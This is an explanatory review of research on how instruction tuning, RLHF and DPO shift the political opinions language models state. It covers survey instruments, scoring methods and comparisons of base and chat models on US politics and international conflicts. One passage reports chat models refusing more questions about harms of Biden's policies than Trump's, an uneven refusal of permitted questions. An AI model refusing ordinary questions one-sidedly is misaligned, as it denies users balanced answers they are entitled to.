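# How Instruction Tuning, RLHF and Political Fine-Tuning Shift the Opinions Language Models State

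## How language models acquire opinions in training and how those opinions are measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token using the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, given the text so far. Developers train these programs in stages to produce assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. When people ask these assistants political questions, the answers often fall into a pattern, such as supporting immigration more often than opposing it. Researchers call that pattern the model's opinion, without implying that the model believes anything. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used the word only for brevity and attributed the views to the people who had shaped the models.

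Language models state different political opinions after assistant training than before it, and further training can push them toward a chosen ideology. To judge the evidence for these claims, readers need to know what the training does and how researchers turn a model's text into a political score.

### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The resulting base model continues the text it is given in the same style, whether that text is the opening of a party manifesto or of an argument on a forum.

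All training after that is called post-training, and it produces a chat model (many papers write "instruct model"). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Later developers have changed the method a good deal, but its outline is still the easiest introduction to post-training.

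The first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to give those answers a high probability. SFT uses the same calculation as pretraining but applies it to a small set of good answers instead of text from the web. When the examples are instructions paired with responses, as they are here, SFT is usually called instruction tuning.

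Preference optimisation follows. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The developers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters would like better. The language model then wrote answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model toward higher scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its objective as

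$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, *r* the reward, π_θ the model in training and π_ref the model it started from, normally the SFT model. The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly the penalty counts. Without the penalty, the model could start producing text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

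The exact optimum of this objective is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to give two answers to a question about taxes, one favouring higher taxes and one lower, and raters prefer the first in 73% of comparisons. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, that corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β at 1, the optimal model gives the first answer 73% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With β at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 0.25, 98%. If training gets close to the optimum, a moderate majority among raters can therefore become near-unanimity in the model's answers.

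Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim but does not need a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that if the best model is the starting model reweighted by reward, an answer's reward can be calculated from how much more probable the new model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can train directly on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model, and adjusts the model most on pairs that it currently ranks the wrong way round.

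### Where political content can enter

Opinions first enter a language model through web text. The developer decides which sites to include and how heavily to weight them, and the people who wrote those pages supply the arguments and vocabulary.

Models can also acquire opinions from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A person or another model has to write the reply to a prompt about abortion, or decide to leave such prompts out. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses two popular SFT datasets: WildChat, which consists of real users' conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca, whose instructions and answers are synthetic. Models wrote the answers in both, so a new model trained on them can pick up an older model's habits on political questions, including any habit of declining to take sides.

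Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open about what shaped their raters' choices. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and picked them partly for skill at spotting harmful text and for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, and the researchers collected only one judgment for most comparisons. The researchers also wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and they list their own preferences among the things the model ends up aligned to. One instruction was to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. That habit may well make an assistant look more neutral on a political questionnaire, although nobody was aiming at neutrality. OpenAI's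 customers also had an influence, because their prompts determined most of what the training covered.

Companies now write much of this guidance down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a public document of intended behaviour that the company trains toward and tests against. Under it, models should be objective by default, which a user can override only by explicit instruction, and should avoid steering users with an agenda. The company concedes that training can lag behind the document or teach something that conflicts with it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company rewards through reinforcement learning. One is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority for its other guidance and training. Guidelines can also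 target one political side. CBS News, citing an investigation by Business Insider, reported that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, instructed its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture".

A deployed chatbot also has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. The system prompt changes answers without any training, so an audit of a chatbot on its own website measures the combined effect of the training and the instructions.

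### The survey instruments

Most researchers measure opinions by giving models questionnaires written for people. Four of them come up repeatedly.

The Political Compass Test is a popular website that presents 62 statements, such as "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral", with four levels of agreement and no neutral option. It places the respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object that its makers have published little about how they developed or tested it, that some statements are loaded, and that others, like one on astrology, have no clear link to politics. The economic axis uses only 18 questions, according to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), so a few changed answers can noticeably shift a model's position on it.

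Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to privacy, with answers from US respondents in 60 demographic groups. Researchers can use it to find which group's answers a model's answers most resemble, without needing a left–right scale.

The World Values Survey is an academic survey of social and political attitudes, run in many countries since the early 1980s. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) lists it among the standard surveys that earlier teams had given to models. Faulborn and colleagues used only its politically relevant items, and their comparison with the Political Compass Test shows how much a model's apparent politics can depend on the choice of statement. GPT-3.5 agreed with the compass statement that people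 who refuse available work should not expect support from society, which counted as a right-wing answer, but it also agreed with the World Values Survey item that government should do more to see that everyone is provided for, which counted as left-wing.

The Cooperative Election Study is a large yearly survey of American adults, run by a group of universities, with questions on voting and specific policies. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) used political questions from the 2022 edition to test OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with instructions to answer as a member of a given demographic group. This procedure tests how well a model imitates Americans, but it is a much less clear guide to the model's default answers.

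### From a question to a score

Bhatia and colleagues give the example question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A researcher can score a model's answer to it in two quite different ways.

In forced choice, the model must pick from a list. The researcher writes the question, then lettered options from A (definitely yes) to D (definitely no), with E for declining to answer, and ends the prompt with "Answer:". Santurkar and colleagues record the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token, so the model does not have to write an answer. Suppose these probabilities are 0.08 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.32 for C, 0.24 for D and 0.05 for E, with the remaining 0.15 on tokens that are not options. They discard that remainder and calculate refusal separately (here 0.05 out of 0.85, or 6%). Rescaling the other four to total 100% gives 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. With the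 options numbered 1 to 4, the average is 2.9, which is closer to "no" and so favors keeping immigration open.

The same numbers can be compared with people's answers. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and over how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. If 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the public chose the four options, the distance is 0.4 steps out of a possible 3, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.4/3, or about 0.87. Unlike simpler measures, the Wasserstein distance treats "definitely yes" as further from "definitely no" than from "probably yes".

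The method's weakness is position bias. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that models favour the option labelled A regardless of its content. In the example, this bias alone would make the model look more hostile to immigration. The paper corrects for it by repeating the question with the answers in every possible order and averaging the results. This removes the bias from the average, but the average may then show little preference for any answer.

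Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions in free text. They asked the model each question without answer options, had it write five answers of up to 256 tokens each, and used another model, GPT-4o, to classify each answer as supporting, neutral toward or opposing immigration, so "yes, stop it" counts as opposing. GPT-4o returns probabilities for the three labels, which the researchers average over the five answers and then over 50 questions on the same topic. For example, a question with three answers clearly classified as supporting, one as neutral and one as opposing scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Two of the researchers checked 100 classified answers by hand and agreed with the classifier on 92% of them.

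Faulborn and colleagues convert stances into a left–right score from −1 (left) to 1 (right). They take the share of answers that agree with right-wing statements minus the share that disagree, do the same for left-wing statements, subtract the left figure from the right one and halve the result. A model that agrees with "stop immigration" 20% of the time and disagrees 60% of the time gets −0.4 on that statement. If it agrees with the opposite statement 60% of the time and disagrees 20% of the time, it gets 0.4 on that one, and its total score is −0.4. Including opposite statements keeps a tendency to say yes from counting as ideology, because a model that agreed equally often with both would score zero.

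Free-text answers are closer to how people use chatbots than multiple-choice answers, and they avoid the lettered list of options. But they add the classifier's errors, and the scoring scheme must assign a category to refusals, balanced essays and vague replies, often "neutral" for all three. The two formats can give different results for the same model, so a study's instrument consists of its questions, prompt wording, answer format and scoring rule.

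### Why base models are hard to survey

Both procedures assume that the model answers the question it is given. A base model continues text, and in text a question is often followed by something other than an answer. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. When asked about a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one.

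Researchers have tried several ways to get survey answers from base models. Bhatia and colleagues add "Response:" after the question. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues write the opening of an interview and let the base model continue as the participant. A judge model then matches the reply to a survey option. Researchers can also read the probabilities a base model assigns to the answer letters, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers were close to uniform after averaging over answer orders. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) left out base models because they did not keep to the answer format.

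Measured opinions also depend on wording. Faulborn and colleagues made the same base model, Llama 2 7B, appear left-wing or right-wing by changing the sentence that introduced the statement. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, cite similar problems in earlier work, so they measure perplexity instead of asking questions. Perplexity is roughly how poorly a model predicts a text, and they measure it on the writings and speeches of different parties. This method works equally well before and after post-training, but a model can predict a party's language well without tending to favor that party in its answers.

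It is also unclear what a base model's answer represents. A base model has learned to continue text by many authors, and the prompt largely determines which kind of author it imitates, whereas a chat model has been trained to respond as one assistant with a fairly stable manner. The same question may therefore measure different things in the two models, and adding "Response:" for one of them makes the prompts slightly different too.

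### Placement and shift

Suppose a chat model scores −0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1, and the base model it was made from scores −0.1. "The chat model is left-wing" is a placement, a claim about where a model sits on a political scale. It relies on the zero point being in the right place, or on a comparison group such as the median voter. The shift is the difference between the scores of two versions of a model on the same instrument, here −0.4 − (−0.1) = −0.3. Bhatia and colleagues compute the same kind of difference for each stance and call it drift magnitude. "Post-training moved the model left" is a directional claim, which concerns only the sign of the shift, here negative.

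Subtracting a base model's score from a chat model's score cancels any error that affects both equally, but the two models may not be subject to the same errors. Because the scores depend so much on the instrument, it is unclear whether it is safer to claim that the chat model is on the left or that its training moved it there.

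## Base and chat models compared on domestic politics

The most direct way to measure a shift is to ask a base model and the chat model made from it the same political questions. Researchers have done this since 2022, mostly with questions about American politics, and in nearly every pair the chat model's answers were further to the left. It is harder to tell how much of the difference is political, because base models answer surveys badly, and models that do so tend to score near the centre. A chat model could therefore seem to have moved left only because it answers the questions properly.

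### The first comparisons

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues tested models on contentious propositions that other language models had written. Later authors cite the work for two different findings. Santurkar and colleagues cite it as finding that models express strong views usually associated with the left, on subjects such as gun rights. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), a study of models' views on US Supreme Court cases, cites it as finding that models express stronger political views after alignment training. A model can state its views more strongly without moving to the left, so the second finding does not show which way the views shifted.

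Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on OpinionQA, their set of Pew survey questions. Four were base models and five had further training on human feedback. The researchers scored how closely each model's distribution of answers matched that of each of 60 demographic groups, averaged over all the questions, with 1 meaning identical distributions. The base models came closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes, and to Protestants and Catholics. Most of OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people.

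The scores behind this result are less dramatic than the summary. OpenAI's base model davinci scored almost the same with conservatives (0.773) and liberals (0.774), while the feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.683 and 0.721. Both scores fell, so the later model resembled liberals less than davinci did. It was closer to liberals than to conservatives only because its score with conservatives fell further. Similarly, the score fell further with people earning under $30,000 (from 0.801 to 0.692) than with those earning $100,000 or more (from 0.777 to 0.708).

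The overall fall comes largely from text-davinci-003's certainty. The model typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer, and no group of people agrees that closely. To compare opinions separately from certainty, the researchers sharpened each group's answers until they were concentrated on the most common one. Text-davinci-003 then matched liberals and moderates well. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which reflects the majority view among Democrats but leaves out the dissent. Preference optimisation could produce this result because it can turn a moderate majority among raters into near-certainty in the model.

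Santurkar and colleagues also point out that the groups whose opinions are closest to those of OpenAI's feedback-trained models resemble the contractors described in the InstructGPT paper, many of whom were young and had college degrees. Almost none of those contractors were 65 or older, and all nine models represented that age group poorly. The match is suggestive at best, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

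The size of the shift varied widely between models. A rough measure of lean is the score with liberals minus the score with conservatives. This is 0.001 for davinci, 0.008 for text-davinci-001 and 0.038 for text-davinci-003. AI21's j1-grande went from −0.014 to 0.008 in its feedback-trained version. Santurkar and colleagues describe that version as similar to the base models, and its scores are similar, but its lean did move toward liberals. OpenAI's small model ada hardly moved, from −0.012 to −0.011. The comparisons are also imperfect, because the companies said little about how they trained their models, j1-grande may already have had some instruction tuning, and davinci may not be the exact base model from which OpenAI made text-davinci-003.

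### Incoherent answers and the political centre

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which is left-wing and libertarian. The base models scored close to the centre on nearly every test.

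The base models' scores were also nearly indistinguishable from those Rozado got by choosing answers at random. Although each prompt listed the permitted answers and ended with a cue such as "I select the answer:", 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the chat models. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each response to a permitted answer. Its matches agreed with his own reading 93% of the time for the chat models, but only 56% of the time for the base models. After correction for chance agreement, the figures were 0.91 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rozado calls the base results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive", which seems right.

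A little arithmetic shows why this matters for measuring shifts. Suppose a share *n* of a model's answers is random, and that random answers average zero on a left–right scale, as they roughly did in Rozado's tests. The model's measured score is then

$$\text{measured score} = (1-n)\times\text{score of the non-random answers}$$

If a base model and a chat model both score −0.4 on their non-random answers, but half of the base model's answers and a tenth of the chat model's are random, their overall scores will be −0.2 and −0.36 respectively. The difference looks like a leftward shift of 0.16, although the two models have the same lean. This kind of false shift is always toward the side the chat model is already on. Since most chat models score left of centre, testing more pairs would produce more leftward shifts, and their agreement would not show that tuning moves models to the left.

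Rozado's follow-up paper, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), added three measures that use text the models write freely. The first counts two-word phrases that one party in the US Congress uses much more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. The second uses GPT-4o mini to label the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The third uses GPT-4o mini to rate how positively the models write about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.

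On all three free-text measures, the base models leaned mildly left and the chat models leaned further left. The base models again appeared centrist only on the orientation tests, which missed this lean. In the index that combines the four measures, every base model scored as less biased than the least biased chat model, Google's Gemma 1.1 2B. Rozado warns that incoherent writing may have weakened the base models' lean in free text too, which would make the true gap between base and chat models smaller than the measured one.

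### Biden and Trump in 2024

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) compared three base models, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen1.5 72B, with their chat versions. The study had each model vote 100 times between Biden and Trump, the presumptive candidates in that year's US presidential election. Half of the prompts listed Biden first and half listed Trump first.

All three chat models voted for Biden every time. Among the base models, Llama gave Biden 85 of its 100 votes, Mixtral 47 and Qwen 100. Qwen comes closest to showing no shift in this study, but its base model already voted for Biden every time, so the vote could not have shown any further movement toward him. The other two results are open to the objection about randomness. Mixtral's 47 to 53 split is about what coin flips would produce, and all 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when Trump's name was listed first.

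The candidates' policies gave the researchers better material. For each of 45 topics they asked what the candidate's policies were, what good they did and what harm they did. A program then scored the tone of each answer using a dictionary of positive and negative words, after the researchers had replaced the candidates' names with letters. The gap between the tone about Biden and the tone about Trump favoured Biden in both kinds of model, and it was wider in the chat models:

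| Question about the candidates' policies | Gap in base models | Gap in chat models | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they are | 0.127 | 0.184 | 0.057 |
| Their positive impacts | 0.070 | 0.159 | 0.089 |
| Their negative impacts | 0.012 | 0.117 | 0.105 |

All three increases were statistically significant. They suggest that post-training strengthened an existing preference, although Potter and colleagues did not test which part of post-training was responsible.

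The increase on negative impacts may have a partly different cause. The 18 chat models in the study refused 36% of questions about the harm done by Biden's policies, compared with 17% of the same questions about Trump's. A polite refusal contains few negative words, so some of the extra gap could come from models refusing more often to criticise Biden rather than criticising Trump more harshly. Users would notice a political difference either way, but a model could learn to refuse from safety training that had little to do with the candidates' policies. Counting words from a dictionary is also imprecise, because a neutral summary of a policy on crime or illegal immigration contains more negative words than a summary of one on parental leave.

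### Thirty versions of each question

Faulborn and colleagues tried to keep their result from depending on any single wording. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, and had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of each one and a version with the opposite political meaning. One of the researchers checked both by hand. For example, one statement favoured a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, and its opposite favoured a leader who works with parliament and answers to the voters. The researchers combined each of the three versions with ten introductions (one of them blank), which made 30 prompts per statement. They ran every prompt three times on each of 11 models and collected 88,110 responses.

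The study tested four models from three families both before and after post-training: Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. It had no base versions of the other three models, which were a larger Falcon chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A classifier sorted the responses into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. If *A*, *D* and *N* are the numbers of responses that agree, disagree and stay neutral on statements from political side *d* (left or right), the study's left–right score, from −1 to 1, is

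$$\text{Bias}_d=\frac{A_d-D_d}{A_d+D_d+N_d}\qquad\qquad \text{Bias}=\frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}}-\text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The researchers calculated bias separately for economic and cultural statements. The formula excludes unrelated responses but counts neutral ones in the denominator. If a model agrees with right-wing statements 50 times, disagrees 30 times and is neutral 20 times, its bias on those statements is 20/100, or 0.2. If it had been neutral 120 times instead, the figure would be 20/200, or 0.1. Hedging therefore moves a model's score toward zero. Chat models often hedge on political questions, so this formula will, if anything, understate how far left their definite answers are.

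All the base models had an overall bias near zero. In all three families, the chat models were clearly to the left of their base versions on both economic and cultural questions. Even the most left-wing models were only about halfway from the centre to the left end of the scale. Size made little difference, as the 13-billion-parameter Llama chat model scored close to the 7-billion one. Chat models stayed to the left of base models across the different introductions, although the choice of introduction could affect whether a base model counted as left or right.

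The base models are again the weak point. The researchers discarded every response that the classifier labelled with less than 90% confidence, which removed about a third of the data, and the classifier was accurate on the rest. But the base models lost more responses than the chat models, both to this rule and to the "unrelated" label, so the margins of error on their scores are much wider. The remaining base responses happened to look like answers to a question, and they may not be typical of how the model continues political text. Faulborn and colleagues doubt that prompting is the best way to test a base model. Their study is good evidence that the shift in these families is leftward and that no single wording is responsible for it. It is weaker evidence about the size of the shift, because the base models' average of around zero, with wide margins, fits both a centrist model and an incoherent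 one.

### Three pairs on the scale of American voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) went further in checking that its base models were answering the questions. It also scored the models on a scale taken from real voters. The questions, from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study, covered policy on subjects such as abortion, guns, immigration, climate and public spending. Under the paper's standard prompt, the model must pretend to be a US voter and answer with a single word, such as "Support" or "Oppose".

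The scale comes from principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of answers on which respondents differ most. Among American voters, this combination separates Democrats from Republicans, and in the 2022 data it accounts for 32% of the variation in answers. Strong Democrats average −3.06 and strong Republicans about 4.2. A model's score is the score a voter with the same answers would get. The scale is easier to interpret than one that depends on somebody's idea of the political centre, because its zero has no special meaning.

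The base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered the full set of questions ten times, five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first. The researchers used each version's most common answer to a question as its response. The last column of the table covers only 2022.

| Model family | Shift on the 2022 survey | Shift on the 2024 survey | Conservative answers, base → chat |
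|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 left | 2.4 left | 37% → 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 left | 1.6 left | 26% → 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 left | 3.0 left | 46% → 20% |

Strong Democrats and strong Republicans were about 7.3 points apart in 2022, so Qwen moved nearly half of that distance and Llama about a seventh. Llama moved less because its base version was already at −1.73 in 2022, between weak and strong Democrats, while the other two were near the middle. All three chat versions ended up around −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat. In 2024 they ended between −1.84 and −2.66, with strong Democrats at −2.53. The chat models therefore differ much less in their final positions than in how far they shifted. A small shift like Llama's may mean that the base model had less far to go, rather than that the company's post-training had less political effect.

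The comparison excludes a fourth pair, Mistral Nemo, because its base version answered every question with whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose". If the options had appeared in only one order, its score would have depended entirely on which policies the survey happened to phrase as proposals to support. Averaging over both orders without looking at the answers would have made it seem perfectly moderate. The chat version would then have appeared to move left from the centre, even though the base version had never expressed a position. Earlier studies that report centrist base models but don't check for this order effect may well include some like Mistral Nemo.

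For the three remaining base models, the most common answer was the same in both orders on more than 85% of the questions. This is strong evidence that they were not answering at random, and it makes the study the best evidence so far that the leftward shift is more than a side effect of better answering. Some non-political habits could still pass this test. For example, a model that tends to say "Support" whatever the proposal would give the same answer in both orders. It would also score somewhere in the middle on a survey that mixes liberal and conservative proposals. Faulborn and colleagues guarded against this by reversing the meaning of their statements. No study has yet combined that safeguard with the check on answer order and a scale based on voters, though doing so would take fairly few resources.

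The prompt asks the model to pretend to be an American voter, so its answers may reflect its impression of a typical voter. Post-training could change that impression without changing what the model says when a user asks for its view. Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the survey without this instruction on their main sample of 43 deployed models. Among the 33 that still took a position on most questions in every variant, agreement with the original answers was about 0.7 after correction for chance, which is fairly high but still allows for a good number of changed answers. Several models declined to take sides when the prompt asked for an answer "as an LLM". The table therefore shows shifts in forced answers, and some users of the same chat models would get no opinion at all.

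Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the partisan pattern, and that pretraining data is not the main cause. Their comparison supports the first claim better than the second, because a base model could already have a lean that appears only once it has learned to answer questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) also found that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in both pretraining and post-training data.

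### Whether chat models answer more consistently

Aldahoul and colleagues also report that post-training made the models' opinions more consistent. They coded each conservative answer as 1 and each liberal answer as −1, and calculated the variance of each model's answers across the 2022 survey. A variance of 1 means an even mix of conservative and liberal answers, and 0 means that all the answers are on one side. The median voter has a variance of 0.79 and the average strong partisan 0.61. Post-training lowered the variance from 0.97 to 0.67 for Falcon, from 0.77 to 0.57 for Llama and from 1.00 to 0.63 for Qwen. The base models' answers were therefore about as mixed as the median voter's or more so, while the chat models' were closer to the average strong partisan's. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory because they did not register it in advance.

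The result is correct, but it adds less than it seems to. When every answer is either 1 or −1, the variance depends only on the share *p* of conservative answers:

$$\text{variance}=1-(2p-1)^2=4p(1-p)$$

Llama's base model gives 26% conservative answers, for which the formula gives a variance of 0.77, exactly the figure reported. Any model that goes from a fairly even mix to about 20% conservative answers must become more "consistent" in this sense. The fall in variance is therefore the same leftward shift in different units, and should not count as separate evidence for it.

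Other studies have measured consistency separately from political lean, with mixed results. When Rozado's 2024 study repeated its tests, a chat model's score typically varied by 6.7% between attempts and a base model's by 18.3%. The gap is probably real, although these percentages are relative to the average score, which inflates them for models that score near zero.

To measure consistency across topics, Santurkar and colleagues found the group each model resembled most overall, then calculated the share of 23 topics on which the model also resembled that group most. Davinci and text-davinci-003 scored nearly the same, at 0.56 and 0.58, while the other OpenAI models with feedback training scored between 0.39 and 0.50. Even text-davinci-003, the most liberal of the nine models overall, was closest to conservatives on religion.

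When Faulborn and colleagues varied the wording that introduced their statements, the scores of the chat models, except GPT-3.5, changed less than those of the base models.

Chat models are more likely than base models to give the same answer when asked the same thing again. Whether they also take a consistent political position across topics seems to vary from model to model, so saying that post-training produces "a more coherent ideology" overstates its effect.

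### Small shifts, and shifts toward neutrality

Post-training may also change how readily a model takes sides, which left–right scores can hide. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed a base model and its chat version toward partisan content by altering their internal activity as they wrote. The base model began to advocate for the chosen side, while the chat model still wrote balanced text with only slight changes of framing. Judged by how partisan its prose was, the chat model was closer to the middle than the base model.

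This is compatible with a leftward shift in surveys. A survey that accepts only "Support" or "Oppose" prevents hedging, so the answers can lean left even if the model would normally avoid the question. But the format cannot fully explain the shift, because Potter et al. and Faulborn et al. also found it in free text. Post-training probably makes models less likely to take sides and also moves the positions they do take to the left. Which effect is stronger will depend on the question and on how strongly the prompt pushes for an answer.

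None of the comparisons below found a rightward shift, but they cover fewer independent cases than the number of studies suggests. Most include Llama models, and the matched pairs since 2024 come only from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon families. Developers also train new models on text generated by existing ones. Rozado suggested in 2024 that this might have spread ChatGPT's left-leaning answers to other companies' models, but doubted that it could explain all of them. If it explains some, several of these shifts have the same origin.

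| Study | Base and chat models compared | Measure | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Four base and five feedback-trained models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs; not exact pairs | Similarity to liberals minus similarity to conservatives | Toward liberals in most; no change for ada | davinci to text-davinci-003: 0.001 to 0.038; j1-grande: −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Rozado (2024) | Five base and 24 chat models; mostly unmatched | 11 political orientation tests | Left | Near the centre to about −4 out of 10 on the Political Compass Test; base answers close to random |
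| Potter and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B, Qwen1.5 72B | Simulated votes | Toward Biden in two; Qwen already at the maximum | 85, 47 and 100 votes out of 100, all rising to or staying at 100 |
| Potter and colleagues | The same three pairs | Tone about Biden's policies minus tone about Trump's | Toward Biden | Gap wider by 0.057 to 0.105 |
| Rozado (2025) | Several base and 20 chat models; mostly unmatched | Index of three free-text measures and three tests | Left | Every base model less biased than every chat model |
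| Faulborn and colleagues | Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B | Agreement with left- and right-wing statements, from −1 to 1 | Left in all three families | From around 0 to clearly negative; wide margins for base models |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Position among US voters | Left in all three pairs, on both surveys | 1.0 to 3.4 points, where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about 7.3 apart |

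## Base and chat models compared on countries and international conflicts

In nearly all the pairs tested on American politics, the chat model was to the left of its base model. But a left–right scale would not capture every difference between developers. For example, a Chinese and an American developer might reward different answers about a conflict between China and Japan. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tests seven base models and their chat versions on such conflicts. Three of the developers are Western (Mistral AI in France, Meta and Google in the United States) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). The models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

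### How the test works

In one of the 79 scenarios, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A says the incursion was a navigation error, and B says it was deliberate. The researchers replaced A and B with pairs drawn from eight countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably.

A model might show position bias, or always side with the country defending its airspace. To cancel these tendencies, the researchers test the incident twice, once with China as the intruder and Japan as the defender and once with the roles swapped, and average the results. Other scenarios name the defending country first, so that the country named first is not always the one that started the trouble.

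The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Suppose a model picks China 80% of the time when China is the defender and 40% of the time when it is the intruder. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, which average to 0.49, a mild preference for China.

The researchers also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should then name the other country, and one that names China both times is probably reacting to the wording. Bladon and Bent kept a scenario only if the preference reversed in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and prompt language (English, French and Chinese), which left 31 of the 79 scenarios. A 50% threshold would have kept 75 scenarios without changing the direction of any effect. They also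 dropped a DeepSeek model because its base version tended to name the same country whichever question they asked.

### Six of seven families

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shows the clearest result. Its base model scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is not distinguishable from zero, and its chat model scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. The table gives the results for English prompts, and its figures for Llama and Gemma are approximate.

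| Model family | Developer's country | Base model | Chat model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | about −0.3 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
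| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western families moved away from China and three of the four Chinese families moved toward it, so six of seven moved toward what the researchers count as the developer's side. This count alone is weak evidence, because if each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (*p* = 0.125). A second test, which also uses the size of each shift, gives *p* = 0.032, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

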